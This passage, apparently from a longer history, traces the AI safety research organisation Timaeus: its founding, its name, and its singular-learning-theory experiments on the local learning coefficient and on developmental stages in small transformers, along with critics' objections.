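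The two advisers were Hubinger and David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", who had recorded an introductory conversation on AI safety for the 2021 Topos summit. Hubinger had also been Hoogland's mentor and a leading funder, so his support is not quite independent evidence of how the wider field saw the project. The founders listed thirteen collaborators, six of whom were at the University of Melbourne. Three others, Carroll, Farrugia-Roberts and Tom Burns, had studied with Murfet or taught at metauni.

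The founders promised that by the end of their current research they would set up "institutional forms" to manage the danger of speeding up AI. When a reader asked whether they would publish everything, they said they did not publish by default and decided project by project. They judged that their current projects posed no significant risk. They answered the worry that recruiting scientists would itself speed up AI by saying that scientists were starting to think about alignment anyway, and that the open question was when they would contribute and on what.

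### The name

Timaeus is the main speaker in Plato's dialogue of the same name. The founders wrote that Plato introduces his theory of forms there and matches the elements of the world with the regular solids. They called this wrong, but saw in it the beginning of the idea that mathematics is unreasonably effective at describing nature. Murfet told The Cognitive Revolution much the same in 2025, calling the dialogue "the first theory of everything". He added that the world in the *Timaeus* is intelligent, so physics becomes a branch of learning theory. He then admitted that he was mostly trying to tease the physicists in the audience.

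Plato's scheme shows what they had in mind. In it, fire is made of tetrahedra, air of octahedra, water of icosahedra and earth of cubes. The first three solids have triangular faces of the same shape, so they can break up and recombine. An icosahedron has twenty faces, a tetrahedron four and an octahedron eight, so in Plato's account one particle of water can turn into one of fire and two of air. The chemistry is false, but it explains a change in the world by counting triangles.

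The founders got some details wrong. Plato had already set out the theory of forms in the *Phaedo* and the *Republic*, which scholars generally date earlier than the *Timaeus*. In the interview, Murfet listed earth, wind and fire alongside the cube, the icosahedron and the dodecahedron. If he meant them to correspond in that order, only the pairing of earth with the cube is right. Plato assigns the dodecahedron to the universe as a whole, not to an element.

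### June or October, and Murfet's part

Accounts of when Timaeus began point to either June or October 2023. In the announcement, the founders wrote that they had begun to plan it in June, the month of the summit. The Manifund application, written between June and October, describes a core team and a six-month project but no organisation called Timaeus. Hoogland told Hsu in 2026 that Timaeus was founded "two and a half years ago", which is too imprecise to settle the date. It makes most sense to say that planning began in June and that Timaeus was founded as a public organisation in October.

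Whether Murfet was a founder depends on what the word means. The Manifund application listed him in the core team, the announcement gave him a director's title, and The Cognitive Revolution introduced him and Hoogland together as the founders. However, another version of the announcement describes him as the mathematician who established the agenda to which Timaeus was contributing, which makes him sound like a close collaborator. Hoogland made a similar distinction when he spoke to Filan (2024) in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, saying that Murfet had put forward the agenda and that Murfet and his students were working on the fundamental theory, while Timaeus concentrated on applications.

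The difference probably reflects Murfet's job. He remained a university mathematician until early 2025, when, according to MATS, he left academia to direct research at Timaeus. Hoogland ran the organisation in the meantime. MATS credits Hoogland with founding it, but Hoogland speaks of co-founders. Murfet clearly founded the research programme. He can also be counted among the four founders of Timaeus because he was in the core team from the start, although he did not work there full-time for its first year.

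## The first months of Timaeus and its continuing tie to Melbourne

Timaeus was already hiring and holding events before it announced itself publicly in October 2023. By then it had just finished a round of hiring for research assistants, and it named Sai Niranjan as the first of several. When it published its first progress report on 28 February 2024, it had three core members, two research assistants and a research lead. Timaeus named George Wang and Zach Furman as research assistants who had worked on its papers. The core members were presumably Hoogland, van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel, since the founders still described Murfet's Melbourne group as a close collaborator.

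The first event was a four-day workshop in September 2023, which the founders organised with colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. A hackathon in Melbourne followed in October. In November academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan came to Oxford for a seven-day conference, and senior researchers then spent two days there on long-term open problems.

Running an institute was new to the team. In a comment under the announcement, a member based at the University of Melbourne, evidently Murfet, wrote that he had plenty of experience supervising students but that "scientific institution building is a next-level problem". He was asking university colleagues for advice, but Timaeus was not purely academic and their experience didn't cover all the hard parts. In February the team had enough money to last until October, paid itself well below the usual rates in AI safety and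 was short of senior researchers.

### Measuring the learning coefficient

The research programme needed a way to measure the learning coefficient in real networks. Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei, all then at Melbourne, published one in August 2023. They later revised the paper with Furman and Wang, and it now stands as *The Local Learning Coefficient* by Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023). The local learning coefficient (LLC) is λ measured around one particular trained network. The procedure has five steps:

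1. Take the trained parameters w* and record their average loss on n data points.
2. Start a random walk at w*. At each step, use a small batch of data to work out which direction lowers the loss, move slightly that way, and add random noise.
3. Include a pull back towards w*, like a spring, so that the walk stays nearby.
4. Discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.
5. Subtract the original loss from this average and multiply by n/log n.

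The result estimates λ. With a million data points, n/log n is about 72,000, so if the loss on the walk averages 0.001 higher, the estimate is about 72. For the ten-square loss in Murfet's example, the method gives the correct answer, 5.

The walk is a standard sampling method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The noise must be strong enough to match a particular "temperature". Watanabe had shown that at this temperature the average loss approximates the free energy well. Using small batches makes the method fast enough for large networks, but removes the mathematical guarantee that the samples are unbiased.

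According to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024), the 2023 version had recovered known values only in models with two parameters. In networks of about two million parameters, it had given consistent answers, but this did not show that they were correct.

Furman and Lau tested the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear step between them. Such a network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so a single matrix could do the same job. Many sets of matrices have the same product, which makes the model highly singular. The mathematician Aoyagi had recently derived its exact learning coefficient. Furman and Lau generated networks of random depth and width, produced data from each, and ran the estimator. The estimates followed the exact values up to 100 million parameters, the size Murfet had been pessimistic about.

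This is good evidence for linear networks. Nobody had exact values for deep nonlinear ones, so Furman and Lau could check those only indirectly. In a small ReLU network, SGLD agreed closely with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. The estimate also stayed the same when they rescaled neighbouring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, as the theory requires. But for that test they set the step sizes by hand using the known scaling factor, which a researcher with an ordinary network wouldn't have.

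Comparing LLC estimates between similar networks may be useful even if the absolute values are inaccurate. In the revised paper, Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. The settings that gave higher accuracy on new images also gave a lower LLC.

### From pentagon to hexagon

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) then investigated whether the jumps that the theory predicts really happen. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, they studied one of the small networks from the Berkeley summit. Four of the five authors were at Melbourne, and the fifth, Jake Mendel, was at Apollo Research.

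Their network is trained to compress six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two and then reconstruct the original six. It assigns each input an arrow in the plane. The group proved that when the arrows form certain regular polygons, the network is at a critical point, where the loss has no slope in any direction. With a pentagon, the network represents five inputs but not the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7. With a hexagon, it represents all six, and the loss falls to 0.0482 while λ rises to 8.5. The hexagon is more complex because it fixes three more parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and the corresponding bias.

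The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would shift from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points. The group sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each of several sizes, and the shift came between 600 and 700 points. More data alone caused it, whereas the jump in Carroll's thesis came from changing the task.

The group then trained the network by gradient descent. One set of runs started close to a four-sided arrangement so that training would pass through several critical points. The loss stayed level near one critical point and then dropped towards the next, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. Chen and colleagues called these drops dynamical transitions and proposed the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which holds that each dynamical transition has a corresponding Bayesian phase transition between the same two arrangements.

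The evidence for this hypothesis is weaker than the evidence for either kind of transition. Gradient descent never went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one transition that sampling had clearly confirmed. Instead, it moved among four-sided arrangements and from those to pentagons. The Bayesian versions of these moves would probably occur at small sample sizes, but the group had trouble classifying its samples below about 400 data points. Its calculations suggested that most of the observed moves have a Bayesian counterpart, but were inconclusive for two.

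### Are there phase transitions outside toy models?

A reader of the October announcement asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in networks other than toy models. Many training runs have an S-shaped loss curve, but the reader suspected that the cause is often more ordinary than a phase transition, such as several parts of the network having to improve together.

Murfet answered that the two kinds of transition are not obviously linked, but that the theory links them. When training moves a network to a region with lower loss and a higher LLC, the free energy formula predicts a Bayesian transition between the same two regions. Researchers can estimate both coefficients and so gather evidence, though not proof, of a Bayesian transition. He conceded that the existence of such transitions in larger networks "is not established yet", but thought it reasonable to be confident.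 He also cited evidence from Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob's work on a network that learns modular addition. The reader accepted the distinction and wished that people who write "phase transition" would say whether they mean more than an S-shaped curve.

Another reader worried that transitions would happen constantly. A member of the team replied that small ones are hard to see, so researchers would find the large ones first. The team member also described how the programme could fail. There might be a few large transitions that anyone can spot, while the ones that matter for alignment are much smaller and can be found only with enormous computing power or much better ideas.

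### Developmental stages

The larger study that Murfet had mentioned came out in February 2024. Carroll introduced it as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, but its title is now *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Wang led the work on a language model with about three million parameters. Hoogland led the work on a model with about 50,000 parameters, trained to predict the next value from examples of an unknown linear rule. Farrugia-Roberts, Carroll and Wei contributed, and Murfet coordinated the project and had the original idea of how to divide training into stages.

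The team saved copies of each model during training, estimated the LLC of every copy, and smoothed the resulting curve. They marked a boundary between stages wherever the curve levelled off, then looked for changes in how the model worked during each stage.

| Model | Training steps | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and starts to use word position |
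| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to learn from its context |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs as many weights in its last layers shrink to zero |
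| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The same decline continues, and the shrinking spreads to earlier layers |

Each model also had a fifth stage in which the team found no significant change.

The match with induction heads is the most convincing part, because other researchers had already shown that these form during training, and calculating the LLC doesn't involve looking for any particular structure. Some of the other matches were easier to find, because the team fixed the boundaries first and then tried a range of measures. Retraining the models from different random starting points gave similar boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues left to future work the question of whether changes in the LLC cause changes in structure, or the reverse.

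Many of the stages were gradual. The stage in which the regression model learned to use examples lasted 39,000 steps. Timaeus therefore stopped calling the stages phase transitions and borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology. It argued that training steps are not the right measure of time for development. That may be so, but the change also weakened the claim. The July agenda had treated transitions as sudden events that would stand out, and a long stretch between two plateaus in a curve is much easier to find than a sudden event.

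A further problem was that the LLC fell during the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth. By Murfet's test, these stages don't look like Bayesian phase transitions in the amount of data, because a region with lower loss and lower complexity should be preferred at every sample size. Hoogland and colleagues pointed out that a falling LLC still lowers the free energy, but they called a full explanation an open problem.

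Timaeus nevertheless wrote in its progress report that the stages were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions, and that it had "validated the basic premises" of the agenda. This is a lot to conclude from one toy model and two small Transformers, although Timaeus added that it didn't expect all structure to form in stages. It also acknowledged that the Lau and Chen papers were mostly or entirely complete before the October launch. The evidence since then came mainly from the Transformer study and the test on linear networks, and Melbourne researchers had worked on both.

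Timaeus planned to spend the rest of 2024 moving from detecting when a structure forms to finding out where it is and what it does. It hoped to analyse GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by the end of the year. It had released a software package, devinterp, so that others could use its methods. It also announced two theoretical projects. One was about how a network's internal structure affects its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The other, on the geometry of program synthesis, returned to the subject of Tom Waring's Melbourne thesis, now in the hope of understanding goal-directedness and power-seeking in AI.

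### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks do well on new data. He had worked on that question himself and had attended the Berkeley summit.

Skalse began with a network that has 500,000 parameters and learns from 50,000 images. It could fit those images in many ways, most of which would fail on new ones. Such networks can often fit randomly assigned labels too, so redundant parameters can't fully explain why they work on new images. They must therefore have a bias towards simple functions. Singular learning theory seems to provide this bias, since the posterior favours regions with low λ, and low λ seems to mean a simple function.

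Skalse rejected the last step. He described a 15-parameter model that learns polynomials up to the fourth degree, and argued that when several polynomials fit the data, the theory favours a complicated one such as x⁴ over a simpler one.

Murfet wasn't sure that λ was lower for the complicated function, and his doubt appears justified. If each of the polynomial's five coefficients is a separate product of parameters, as his reply implies, each adds one half to λ whether it has to equal zero or one, so λ = 5/2 for 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴. The example works if the constant term is instead the cube of a parameter, because λ is then lower for x⁴ than for the constant function 1. Murfet agreed that models of this kind exist, so the argument still holds despite the faulty example.

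Skalse's underlying objection was that the theory abstracts away from a learner's prior and from which parameters produce which functions, although how the learner generalises depends on both. He also thought the theory's reliance on unlimited data made it uninteresting, because classical learning theory already shows that learners generalise when they have enough data. He doubted that singular points would dominate the posterior in networks with ReLU units, whose loss is not smooth. He did not object to treating gradient descent as Bayesian learning, because he thought the two were similar in practice. Murfet was more worried about this assumption.

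His own explanation resembled the counting argument a reader had put to Carroll. He added that simple functions take up exponentially more of a neural network's parameter space than complex ones, so nobody needs singular learning theory to see why training usually finds a simple one.

Murfet replied that the puzzle had two parts. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. It does narrow the second question. In Watanabe's theory, the expected error of a parameter drawn from the posterior is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the best achievable loss and ν is the singular fluctuation. One can then ask why neural networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν. Skalse said that Murfet had put his criticism better than he had himself.

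Other replies tried to restore the link between low λ and simplicity. One commenter imagined a network with four hidden units learning from data generated by a network with three. The spare unit leaves extra freedom in the parameters, so λ is lower when the data are simpler. Skalse answered that this argument requires the additional assumption that small networks describe the world well. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought that Skalse's explanation could count as part of singular learning theory, since it is also a theory of how singular models learn.

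The exchange also changed how Murfet presented the theory. He had met people at Berkeley and elsewhere who believed that it had solved the second half of the puzzle, and he said Skalse's criticism of how it had been explained online was fair. He wrote that, for the time being, the theory was useful for understanding phase transitions and the structures that emerge in networks. Skalse agreed that it might be useful there, so the case for the programme depended largely on experiments like those of Chen and Hoogland.

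### After February 2024

Those experiments became more detailed with the refined LLC, which Hoogland described to Filan in November 2024. The team had used it to find a previously unknown circuit in a language model. The refined LLC measures the coefficient for one part of a network, or on one kind of data, so it helps locate a change as well as detect it.

Murfet joined Timaeus full-time in early 2025. That September, Hoogland's *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) presented interpretability and alignment as the theory's two main applications. Like Murfet, Hoogland compared AI to the steam engine, but his point was that engineers had needed a science of steam engines to prevent disasters. The founders have continued their work within Resolution since the 2026 merger.

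The free energy formula remains in dispute. Vaintrob, whose work on modular addition Murfet had cited in support of the theory, later argued in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formula's errors could be very large with realistic amounts of data, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters.

Use of the LLC has spread. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes its jumps during training as an observed fact and still calls them phase transitions. But the sampler still has no guarantee of converging, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out, and choosing its settings can take a lot of computation. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) gives an example from the devinterp package. With settings carried over from a different network, the estimate was 157 ± 57. After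 recalibration, it was 117 ± 2. For a single inactive unit, no setting worked and the estimate came out negative, which a true learning coefficient cannot be.
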